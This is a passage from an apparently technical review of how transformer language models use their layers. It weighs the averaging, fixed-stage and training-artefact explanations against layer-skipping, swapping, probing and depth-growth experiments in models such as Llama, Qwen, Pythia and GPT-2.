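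The fit has weak points. Liu and colleagues proposed the formula instead of deriving it, and the deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, which makes the contributions of depth and width hard to separate. When they refitted the formula to resampled data, the exponent was 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so much smaller than the first error estimate that the true precision is unclear. The fit is consistent with the original Chinchilla analysis, although both use the same models. If both exponents are 1, the best way to use additional parameters, with $N \propto m^2\ell$, is to increase width and depth together. The loss from limited size then falls as $N^{-1/3}$, close to the exponent of 0.34 in the original analysis.

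### Why averaging gives one over depth

Suppose that the middle layers together have to add a vector $t$ to the stream. Each layer estimates the whole of $t$ with an error $e_i$ and adds a fraction $1/\ell$ of its estimate. The total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \frac{t + e_i}{\ell} = t + \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} e_i.$$

If the errors are independent, average to zero and have mean squared size $\sigma^2$, their cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared error of the total is

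$$\frac{1}{\ell^2}\cdot \ell\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\ell}.$$

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss also falls as $1/\ell$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.48$, the squared error is 0.02 for a stack of 24 layers and 0.01 for a stack of 48.

Real layers are unlikely to err independently. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give the exact version for an average of $\ell$ predictions. If $A$ is the mean squared error of a single prediction and $C$ is the mean product of the errors of two different predictions, the loss is

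$$C + \frac{A - C}{\ell}.$$

Averaging removes only the second term. With $A = 0.48$ and $C = 0.12$, going from 24 to 48 layers lowers the loss from 0.135 to 0.1275, and no number of layers brings it below 0.12.

If the layers take finer steps along a smooth path as depth increases, the loss falls with depth at a different rate. With $\ell$ layers, each straight step has length $1/\ell$ and misses the curve by about $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, they add up to about $\sqrt{\ell}/\ell^2 = \ell^{-3/2}$, and squaring this gives a loss of about $1/\ell^3$. Doubling the depth would then divide this part of the loss by eight instead of two.

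### The teacher and student models

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on small residual networks made only of MLPs. A teacher network with 128 layers and random weights turned random inputs into probability distributions, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce them. The teacher's stream followed a smooth path when all its layers shared weights, but its path resembled a random walk when each layer had its own random weights. A student cannot approximate a random walk by taking finer steps.

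With the random-walk teacher, the students' depth exponent was close to 1. Their updates were also similar in size, shrank as $1/\ell$ and were nearly perpendicular to their neighbours, as in the middle of the language models. With the smooth teacher, the exponent started near 1 and approached 3 during training. Liu and colleagues also had each student layer first estimate the halfway point, which is a more accurate way to follow a curve. This raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it near 1 with the random-walk teacher, so only the smooth teacher's students were following a path. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models probably average rather than follow a path.

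The weak step is the comparison with fully trained students. When the smooth teacher gave sharply peaked distributions, with most of the probability on a few outcomes, students trained so slowly that their exponent was still near 1 at the end. Next-token predictions are often peaked too, so an exponent of 1 in a language model could mean either averaging or smooth refinement that training hasn't finished. The low correlation between neighbouring updates favours averaging, but updates were far from parallel even in the smooth teacher's students.

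Peng and colleagues investigated why layers might come to resemble an ensemble. In their task, a model is given many labeled inputs and must average the labels of the two most similar to a new input. Without a softmax, a model whose attention used raw match scores stopped improving after one or two layers. With the softmax, every layer could focus on the relevant inputs, and extra layers kept lowering the loss with an exponent near 1. Part of this result is built into the design, because every layer reads the same unchanged inputs and the model averages the layers' contributions. Versions that let layers change what later layers read showed similar signs of $1/\ell$ scaling, but Peng and colleagues have no clear theory for them.

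### Skipping one layer at a time

None of these measurements shows whether later layers build on what earlier ones write. Csordás and colleagues tested this by intervention in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models. They skipped a layer $s$ and measured how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert},$$

where $u_l$ is the normal update and $\bar{u}_l$ is the update with layer $s$ missing. If a later layer normally adds $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and now adds $(3, 3)$, then $D = 1/5 = 0.2$. They reported the largest value they found over positions and prompts.

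In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to some position in the text and recorded changes only after that position. This shows whether later tokens depend on what the layer wrote at earlier ones.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the results changed sharply about halfway up the stack. Layers in the first half made large additions relative to the size of the stream, and skipping one changed the updates of many later layers, including at future tokens. In the second half, the additions were much smaller except in the last few layers, and skipping a layer had little effect on future tokens. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results. Qwen 3 32B instead used all its layers, and its early layers seemed to work independently until around layer 40, where the model began to combine information across positions.

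Most of these results come from ten questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Csordás and colleagues took maxima over prompts, so a small sample can miss the prompt on which a late layer matters. But maths is a sensible choice because it should require a model to build on intermediate results.

They also checked directly whether harder problems use more depth. For each layer they took a measure of its effect, $e_l$, and computed a depth score

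$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

which is the average layer number weighted by effect. Three layers with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have a score of 1.5, and reversing the effects raises it to 2.5. They used questions that chain together a known number of facts, and competition maths problems graded by difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with the number of steps or with difficulty. In individual examples, the model stopped using the tokens for later steps of a calculation at about the same depth as those for earlier steps. If it had fed each result into the next step, the later tokens should have mattered deeper in the stack.

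*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the work to Qwen-2.5. The effective share of the layers stayed about the same regardless of model size, training for long reasoning, or task difficulty, from everyday language questions to hard competition maths. Other evidence suggests that depth use does vary. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers mostly predict common tokens, and later layers refine these predictions to fit the context. In multi-token answers to factual questions, the first token needed more layers than the rest. Csordás and colleagues found, in a few examples examined by hand, that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that adding layers gradually during training also leads to better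 use of depth, so the pattern in Llama is not inevitable.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a deeper one, Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the deep model's stream from the shallow model's. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. They conclude that the deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers. This is evidence against new kinds of computation at the top of the deeper model, but it comes from one pair of models. It also doesn't show that the layers within a model are alike, because two models that carry out the same sequence of distinct steps, with one using more layers for each step, would produce the same match.

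The two main studies also report conflicting findings. Liu and colleagues describe updates of even size throughout the middle layers, whereas Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop in size at the centre of the stack. They used different measures and mostly different models, so update sizes may simply vary more in Llama 3.1 than in Pythia.

### Objections and replies

Late layers matter a good deal for the prediction at the current position. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on all predictions, including the one at the position where they skipped it, the effect was substantial. They argue that late layers refine the probabilities of the next token, mostly independently of one another, and don't prepare anything for later tokens. This fits the view well, since small corrections can be important together. But the size of the effect rules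 out the stronger claim that the second half of the model is useless.

The first and last layers do not fit this view, and nobody who holds it claims that they do. Liu and colleagues used this exception to test the view. If only $\ell - 2$ layers take part in the averaging, a formula with $\ell - 2$ in place of $\ell$ should fit better. The exponent moved in the right direction, from $1.2 \pm 0.3$ to $1.1 \pm 0.2$, but the change is well within the error.

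Experiments on factual recall are harder to reconcile with the view that the middle layers all do similar work. Liu and colleagues repeated causal tracing on Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" and then restored the stream at one layer and position at a time. Two groups of layers stood out. Restoring the stream at the landmark's name brought back "Seattle" in the earlier group, and restoring it at "downtown" did so in the later group.

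They reply that layers form functional groups and that averaging happens within each group, so a deeper model has larger groups rather than more of them. They note that the groups in published traces of other models span roughly the same share of the stack. They also note that recovery fluctuated from layer to layer within each group, as if each layer held a noisy copy of the same fact. This second point is weak because restoring the stream restores everything that earlier layers have written, so a wide band of successful layers would appear even if a single layer had supplied the fact. The fluctuations might come from redundancy, but they might also come from a mismatch between the one restored vector and the noisy ones around it. The trace covers a single prompt, since the five smaller Pythia models they tried could not answer it even without noise.

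Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that the middle layers have a distinctive role. They gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a probe to recognise such patterns from layer updates on one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to read. Using the same skip measure as Csordás and colleagues, they also found that later layers depended most on these middle layers. A probe shows only that information is present, and the main analysis again used ten GSM8K questions. Still, the skipping results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all middle layers are interchangeable. They are compatible with layers forming functional groups, but a version of the view that allows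 such groups is close to the rival view that layers do different jobs in a fixed order.

Layers that estimate the same vector with independent errors should produce updates that agree slightly in direction on average, because the updates share a common part. In most of the model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, successive updates instead partly oppose each other. Some layers may therefore be correcting the layers before them instead of adding independent estimates. Their updates would still be small corrections, but the layers would not form an ensemble.

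Corrections of similar size don't necessarily have the same function, since two layers can each turn the stream by 26 degrees for unrelated reasons. Swapping layers is a more direct test, because layers that estimate the same thing should work almost as well in each other's places. Veit and colleagues swapped blocks, but only those with matching dimensions, which in a ResNet means blocks from the same stage. Their result is consistent with all blocks being alike, or only those within each stage.

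## The view that layers do different jobs in a fixed order

All layers of a transformer have the same dimensions, so researchers can swap any two of them, which they cannot do with the blocks of a ResNet. If a language model has stages, they come from training, not from its design. Researchers who think such stages exist usually say that early layers turn word pieces into words, middle layers work out what the text is about and recall relevant facts, and late layers convert the result into a prediction. On this view, a layer can resemble its neighbours and still do a different job from a layer ten layers later.

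### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, experimented on 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They deleted one layer at a time or swapped it with the next, then ran each altered model on a million tokens of text without further training.

The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, measured by how often the most probable token was the right one, so a model that had guessed 40% of tokens correctly would still guess between 29% and 38%. Changes to the early and final layers did the most damage. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but removing a middle layer did little harm. This pattern led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages, each with a sign that researchers can look for in other models.

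| Stage | Proposed job | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and phrases | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the task and of the things mentioned | Probes get better at recovering meaning from the stream |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
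| Residual calibration | Suppress irrelevant features and settle the final probabilities | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

For the second stage, they trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In every model, the probes' accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then fell. Probes show where information is available, not where the model uses it. The paper's published version calls the four stages a hypothesis, whereas an earlier version called them a framework and named the last one "residual sharpening".

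### The first layer

When the first layer runs, the stream at each position contains only the vector for that position's token. If one ignores attention, the layer's output depends on nothing but the token $t$:

$$E'(t) = E(t) + \mathrm{MLP}_0(\mathrm{Norm}(E(t))),$$

where $E(t)$ is the token's vector from the lookup table. An engineer could compute $E'(t)$ once for every token and store the results in a second table, so this part of the layer works as an extension of the first. The later layers learned to work from $E'(t)$. Deleting the first layer gives them $E(t)$ instead, which is unlike anything they received in training. The removal can therefore be catastrophic even if the layer does little with the surrounding text.

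Experiments in Llama 2-7B support this account. Busigin and Pinter took split words that shared a last piece and copied component outputs at that piece from one word to another. Copying any first-layer component's output had no effect, so the layer had not yet brought over any useful information about the earlier piece. But zeroing the first layer's MLP output there did about as much damage as zeroing the second layer's, which did the most. The model therefore needed the first layer's MLP, apparently for what it does to each token separately. GPT-2 may be different, because Kamoda and colleagues found first-layer heads whose weights match one word piece to another. Other heads in that layer mostly match tokens to themselves and are less likely to help join word pieces.

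The first layer is also hard to replace with another layer. Garcia (2026, *No Free Swap*) copied the weights of each layer of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium into the place of every other layer and measured the KL divergence on 100 prompts, keeping the larger value from the two directions for each pair. The divergence was 2.60 nats for the first two layers and 0.036 for the fifth and sixth, the most similar pair. Garcia reports that the last layer is equally distinctive, with more than 2 nats for every pair that includes it. But Garcia also reports that every adjacent pair except the first two layers was below 0.1, which would include the last two layers, so these results are good evidence only about the first layer.

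### Joining word pieces

In 2024, *From Tokens to Words* used the logit lens to find MLPs whose updates could be read as a whole word when the input split that word into tokens, such as "eat" and "ing". Zeroing these updates sharply reduced how often the word could be recovered, while the paper reports little or no effect from zeroing the updates of the same number of randomly chosen MLPs. The comparison is partly circular because it used the logit lens both to choose the MLPs and to judge the result.

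Busigin and Pinter's patching avoids this problem and identifies smaller parts. Copying the outputs of three heads in Llama 2-7B's second layer closed 39% of the gap between failed and successful words, compared with 53% for copying the layer's whole attention output. One head alone closed 17%. Almost all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, and patching queries, keys or attention weights made hardly any difference. The heads therefore attend to the first piece in much the same way whatever it is, and the words differ in the information the heads bring over from it.

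Words with more pieces take more layers. Copying the stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by the third layer for two-piece words and by the seventh for six-piece words. The middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the stream at all the middle pieces with values from a failed word, the match at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words, even though both words had the same middle pieces.

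Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps, attention and then an MLP, in all twelve models they tested. The steps took one to five layers in models with rotary encoding, which gives attention heads direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models with a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter suggest that heads in the older, learned-vector design must first work out relative positions, but they did not test this. Their results support an early joining stage across model families, but not at a fixed layer number.

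### Retrieving facts

By 2023, researchers had a three-step account of how a model completes a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", drawing on causal tracing by Meng and colleagues and later work by Geva and colleagues. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the steps. First, attention in early layers gathers the pieces of the name at its last token. MLPs then add facts about the person at that position. Finally, attention from the end of the prompt selects the fact needed to complete it.

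An MLP is well suited to the second step. Leaving out constant terms, its output on a normalised stream vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row in the first matrix, $v_i$ is its column in the second, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. If $k_i$ matches the direction that stands for the bridge and $v_i$ points towards "in San Francisco", the neuron adds the location whenever the bridge comes up. This is the simplest case, in which one neuron in one layer stores one fact.

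Hochman and colleagues tested whether retrieval is confined to one layer in two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly. They first froze the stream at the subject's tokens after a given layer, so that every later layer received the same vectors there, and looked for the earliest layer after which they could do this and still get the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, although for some facts it was layer 15 or even 20.

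The researchers then searched for layers that the subject's representation could bypass. Each bypassed layer received the stream from a run about someone else, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", that layer was not needed to process Merkel's name. The remaining paths averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and 33% of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. Retrieving a typical fact therefore takes several layers, which are not always adjacent.

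When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, it found a second, usually longer path for more than 80% of the facts in each model. In Llama, these paths ended on average around layer 14 when the bypassed layers received another subject's state, and around layer 18 when they received an earlier state of the same subject, so the measured depth depends on the test. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these paths in normal runs. Their search was greedy, extending one path step by step, so it may have missed others.

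These results may help explain why the best layers for changing a fact often differ from the ones that causal tracing identifies, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any step the fact depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there.

Models also differ in which sublayers matter most for recalling facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLPs damaged recall most in Llama 3.1 8B, as in GPT models, but blocking early attention damaged it most in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models. This doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because blocking it could also prevent the model from assembling the name, leaving the MLPs with nothing to match.

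### Prediction and suppression neurons

In the upper layers, researchers can calculate a neuron's direct effect on the prediction from its weights. Multiplying the neuron's output vector by the output matrix, $W_U v_i$, gives its effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens, such as those ending in "-ing", and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of such a set. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is, is positive for the effects of a prediction neuron and negative for those of a suppression neuron. For example, if a neuron adds 1 to the logit of one token in ten and nothing to the others, the skewness is 2.67, and if it subtracts 1 instead, the skewness is −2.67.

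Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of a model's depth. The logit-lens prediction approached the model's final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were becoming more common. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumbered prediction neurons, and the MLP outputs were largest in all 16 models. The proportions varied a lot between model families. The best Phi models had nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, several times as many as GPT-2 or Pythia.

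They call the third stage "ensembling" because groups of neurons seem to do better than single ones. In GPT-2 XL, they trained probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. But a probe with more inputs will usually do better, so this is weak evidence that the model itself combines the neurons this way.

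Suppression neurons are different from the opposition between successive layers that Patrawala and colleagues found. Phi models lack that opposition, even though the best of them have an especially high density of suppression neurons.

To test what the last stage does, Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of layers, so that layers 5 to 7, for example, ran in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7. They measured the entropy of the prediction,

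$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x),$$

which is lower when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of "mat", "sofa" and "floor", it is 0.80 nats. Repeating blocks in the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy, and repeating them at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. This fits the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction, but it doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible, because the repeated blocks contain prediction neurons and attention heads too.

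Suppression can make a prediction more or less confident. Removing "floor" leaves 0.78 for "mat" and 0.22 for "sofa", and the entropy falls to 0.53. Lowering "mat" to 0.5 instead, and raising the others to 0.3 and 0.2, increases the entropy to 1.03. "Calibration" means matching confidence to accuracy, so it covers both cases. In several open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions, the upper layers kept adjusting confidence after the answer had stopped changing. Shifting the stream along a few directions improved calibration without reducing accuracy. "Calibration" therefore seems a better name for the last stage than the older one.

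### How well the stages hold up

The robustness that Lad and colleagues found would also be expected if most layers made similar corrections, so swapping neighbouring layers cannot show which view is right. In a 24-layer model with four stages, only three of the 23 possible swaps cross a boundary between stages. The other 20 exchange two layers from the same stage, and both views predict that these swaps do little harm.

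Comparisons between distant layers are more informative. In Garcia's experiment, 98 of the 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium had a divergence below 0.1 nats. Nine of the ten most similar pairs were within the fifth to ninth layers, and the divergence grew gradually outside that range. A middle layer can often replace a nearby one, but most pairs of layers are not interchangeable. This is evidence against the idea that all middle layers do the same work, although it comes from one small, old model and depends on how low the divergence must be for two layers to count as interchangeable.

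Lad and colleagues also examined what swapped components add to the stream in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the range they assign to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an update more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual update. This is what we would expect if neighbouring layers make similar corrections. From about halfway up the stack, a moved MLP instead kept producing its usual update, which was nearly perpendicular to those of its neighbours. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign of specialisation, but layers that make independent, noisy estimates of the same thing can also produce nearly perpendicular updates. The location of the change is more informative, because it is close to where Csordás and colleagues found that layers in Llama 3.1 70B stop having much effect on later tokens. The attention results were less consistent, with neighbouring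 sublayers in the second half growing more alike in GPT-2 XL and less alike in Pythia.

Experiments that repeat layers also give mixed evidence. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that running a block of four middle layers twice, without further training, improved results on several simple reasoning tasks. A second pass should help little if the first had completed the block's job, so these layers may be refining their results step by step. But the paper also reports that swapping pairs of layers did more damage in a model built from four layers that run six times in sequence than in an ordinary model. Layers can therefore be part of a repeated process and still need to run in a particular order.

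The boundaries between stages are also hard to place, partly because tokens do not move through them together. In Llama 2-7B, a two-piece word is mostly assembled by the third layer and a six-piece word only by the seventh. In Llama 3.1 8B, facts about a subject are ready by about layer 5 on average. If the two models are similar, a model might still be assembling a long name after it has retrieved a fact about a shorter name in the same sentence. Averaging over a million tokens would make the change between stages look gradual even if it were abrupt for every token, and would hide any tokens that skipped a stage.

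Lad and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the boundaries as approximate, allow several stages to share a layer, and note that individual tokens may follow their own paths. Like Veit and colleagues, they argue that models are robust to deleting layers because a residual network contains many paths, so a model can have stages without depending on every layer in them. They also expect repeated refinement within the second stage. These replies are reasonable, but they leave fewer ways to prove the hypothesis wrong. The order of the stages can still be tested. For example, a model should identify a name before it retrieves facts about the person.

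Hochman and colleagues looked for this step by copying the subject's representation from each layer on a fact's path into a second prompt meant to make the model spell out the name. They recovered the full name from at least one layer in only 13% of Llama's main paths and 9% of Qwen's. The models may have retrieved most of the facts without first forming a complete representation of the name, which would contradict the proposed order. Alternatively, they may have represented the name in a form that the second prompt could not get them to spell out.

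## The view that deep layers are idle because of how models are trained

If a language model works almost as well without one of its later layers, the reason might be that predicting text doesn't take that many steps. Some researchers instead blame the usual way of building and training models, which they think leaves later layers with little influence even though those layers could do useful work. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the curse of depth.

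They removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2-13B and retested each model on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually lowered the model's score only slightly. This result also fits the other views, so the case for a design fault depends on experiments that change the design.

### Moving the normalisation

Pre-normalisation leaves the stream itself alone. Older transformers used post-normalisation, which normalises the stream after every addition:

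$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_l + f_l(h_l)\big),$$

where $f_l$ is the sublayer. In BERT-Large, a post-normalised model, Sun and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with late layers mattering more than early ones. BERT also differs from the other models in its training task, and they tested it on a different benchmark. They therefore trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where the normalisation sits. In the pre-normalised model, removing almost any layer after the first did negligible harm. In the post-normalised model, the late layers mattered and the early ones were nearly redundant.

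This is good evidence that the design determines which layers are redundant, but weaker evidence that it causes the redundancy, because the post-normalised model also had redundant layers, at the other end of the stack. Post-normalisation is also not a practical remedy, because it made training fail in their models with 250 million parameters or more, giving perplexities above 1,300 compared with 22 or less under pre-normalisation.

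The task may also affect how much deep layers contribute. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images and text, removing late layers from the language part did little harm, but the layers of the image part were all about equally important. Sun and colleagues suggest that the curse of depth may be stronger in networks that generate text token by token.

### Growth of the residual stream

Post-normalisation holds the stream at a fixed size, whereas pre-normalisation lets it grow. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, give a simple derivation of the growth rate. Suppose that each layer adds an independent random update of length 1. Leaving out the original token vector, the stream entering layer $l$ is the sum of $l$ updates. Independent updates are perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add:

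$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_l\rVert^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{l-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_k\rVert^2 = l.$$

The stream's length is therefore about $\sqrt{l}$, so a new update of length 1 is about $1/\sqrt{l}$ times as long as the stream. This ratio is about a half at layer 4 and about an eighth at layer 64. The update turns the stream by 27 degrees at layer 4 and by 7 degrees at layer 64.

Later layers could keep their influence by producing longer updates. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes two obstacles. Longer updates require larger weights, and most training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The normalisation also removes the stream's length from the layer's input. If the streams at two tokens point in the same direction but have lengths of 10 and 40, the layer receives the same vector for both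 and adds the same update. An update of length 5 is half the length of the first stream and an eighth the length of the second.

Neither obstacle is absolute. The normalisation multiplies its result by trainable gains, and Franke and colleagues think that later layers probably use larger gains to produce larger outputs. At least one model, Pythia-410m, does compensate. Liu and colleagues found that its stream turns by a steady angle of about 26 degrees with each update. If the updates are perpendicular to the stream, each is about half as long as the stream it joins, so the updates must lengthen as the stream does. Csordás and colleagues found that the updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B don't keep up with the stream's growth. The derivation therefore describes a tendency that training can counteract to different degrees in different models.

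### The theorem of Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim about derivatives, which measure how a small change in a layer's input affects its output. For a pre-normalised sublayer, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\Big) = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\, \mathrm{Norm}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Normalising divides the stream by its standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical size of its entries. When $\sigma$ is large, a given change in the stream hardly alters what the sublayer receives, and the second term is small.

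The theorem assumes that the stream's vectors and the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The proof also treats attention as spread evenly over all positions. Under these assumptions, Sun and colleagues show that the variance $\sigma_l^2$ grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The derivative of the model's last layer output $y_L$ with respect to its first layer input $x_1$ then satisfies

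$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\rVert \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the sizes of the weights and the dimensions of the network. If the variance grows exponentially, the product stays below a fixed number however many layers the model has. They conclude that very deep layers act almost as identity maps. If the variance grows linearly, the bound keeps rising with depth.

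The exponential case conflicts with the theorem's assumptions. A sublayer with a normalised input and weights of fixed typical size produces updates of bounded typical length, say $c$. After $l$ updates the stream can have grown by at most about $cl$, so its variance grows no faster than $l^2$. Exponential growth requires the weights or gains to increase with depth, and then $A$ and $B$ are no longer constants. With weights of fixed size, each layer's derivative still approaches the identity as the stream grows, but more gradually than in the exponential case.

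Sun and colleagues plotted the derivatives of Llama 2-7B's layers and found them closer to the identity at greater depth, which agrees with this weaker version. But a derivative near the identity doesn't show that a layer is idle. A layer that adds the same long vector to every text has a derivative of exactly $I$, and removing it could still ruin the predictions. Derivatives near the identity are also what we would expect if layers make small corrections, and on that view they aren't a defect.

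### LayerNorm Scaling

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ (counting from 1) by $1/\sqrt{l}$. This halves the input to layer 4 and reduces the input to layer 64 to an eighth, so later layers start out adding smaller updates and the stream grows less. The method adds no parameters.

In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, LayerNorm Scaling reduced the variance after the last layer from about 175 to 25, and perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76. Perplexity also fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with a billion parameters, and the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Sun and colleagues checked how much the model used its deep layers only in the 130-million-parameter case. In that model, removing a late layer hurt performance more with the scaling than without it, and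 neighbouring layers produced more distinct representations.

It isn't obvious why smaller updates should give late layers more influence. Suppose that updates that would have had length 1 now have length $1/\sqrt{l}$. The squared length of the stream entering layer 64 is then

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{63} \approx 4.7,$$

so its length is about 2.2. Layer 64 adds an update of length 0.125, which is about 6% of the stream, compared with 12.5% without scaling. At the start of training, LayerNorm Scaling therefore makes the late layers' relative contribution smaller. Any increase in their influence has to come from the way the weights develop afterwards.

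One comparison in the paper also casts doubt on whether lower variance explains the better predictions. Scaled initialisation, an older method, starts some of the weights at smaller values but doesn't otherwise change training. It lowered the perplexity of the 130-million-parameter model to 26.04, achieving about 70% of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling, even though the variance in the late layers still grew about as much as in the ordinary model.

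### Models grown during training

Another way to change how a model uses its depth is to start with a shallow model and add layers during training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compares two such methods with ordinary training and with LayerNorm Scaling. The comparison used models with 360 million parameters and 32 layers, trained on 200 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, trained on 400 billion tokens.

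Both growing methods start with four layers and repeatedly insert four more in the middle. MIDAS, the older method, copies an existing block of four layers. LIDAS, which the paper introduces, copies the four layers around the exact middle of the stack, even if they span two blocks. The copies start identical and diverge as training continues. The 1.7-billion-parameter model grows in six stages, each longer than the last, and has all its layers for only about the last 40% of training. This saves about 22% of the computation.

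The grown models of this size used their late layers more than the ordinary model did. The researchers tested this on a task that requires keeping track of variables, reading out predictions early with a trained correction for each layer. The ordinary model's accuracy reached its final level by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, which weight each layer by its effect on later predictions. With LayerNorm Scaling, accuracy peaked earlier and the depth score was lower than in the ordinary model.

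| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Loss on unseen text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

These results support the claim that training affects how much a model uses its late layers, since the ordinary and grown models end up with the same architecture and see the same mixture of data. The link between using depth and reasoning well is less clear. LayerNorm Scaling raised the score on the simple reasoning tasks by almost ten points while shifting computation to earlier layers. The scores are also noisy, since at 360 million parameters MIDAS scored 28.2% on these tasks with one random seed and 34.1% with another, while the ordinary model scored about 30% with both.

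Using more layers did not improve general text prediction either. LIDAS reached the same loss as ordinary training, with less computation. If the ordinary model's late layers were wasted capacity, a model that used them should predict text better.

Growth also changed what the layers do. The middle of the grown models consisted of four-layer blocks with a repeating internal pattern. For example, skipping the second layer of a block strongly affected the third, which drew directly on almost all earlier layers. Swapping two blocks did much less damage than in the ordinary model, but reversing the order of four layers across a block boundary did a lot of damage. The blocks were therefore fairly interchangeable while the layers inside them had different roles, a combination that neither of the two previous views predicts.

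### Why the results on LayerNorm Scaling differ

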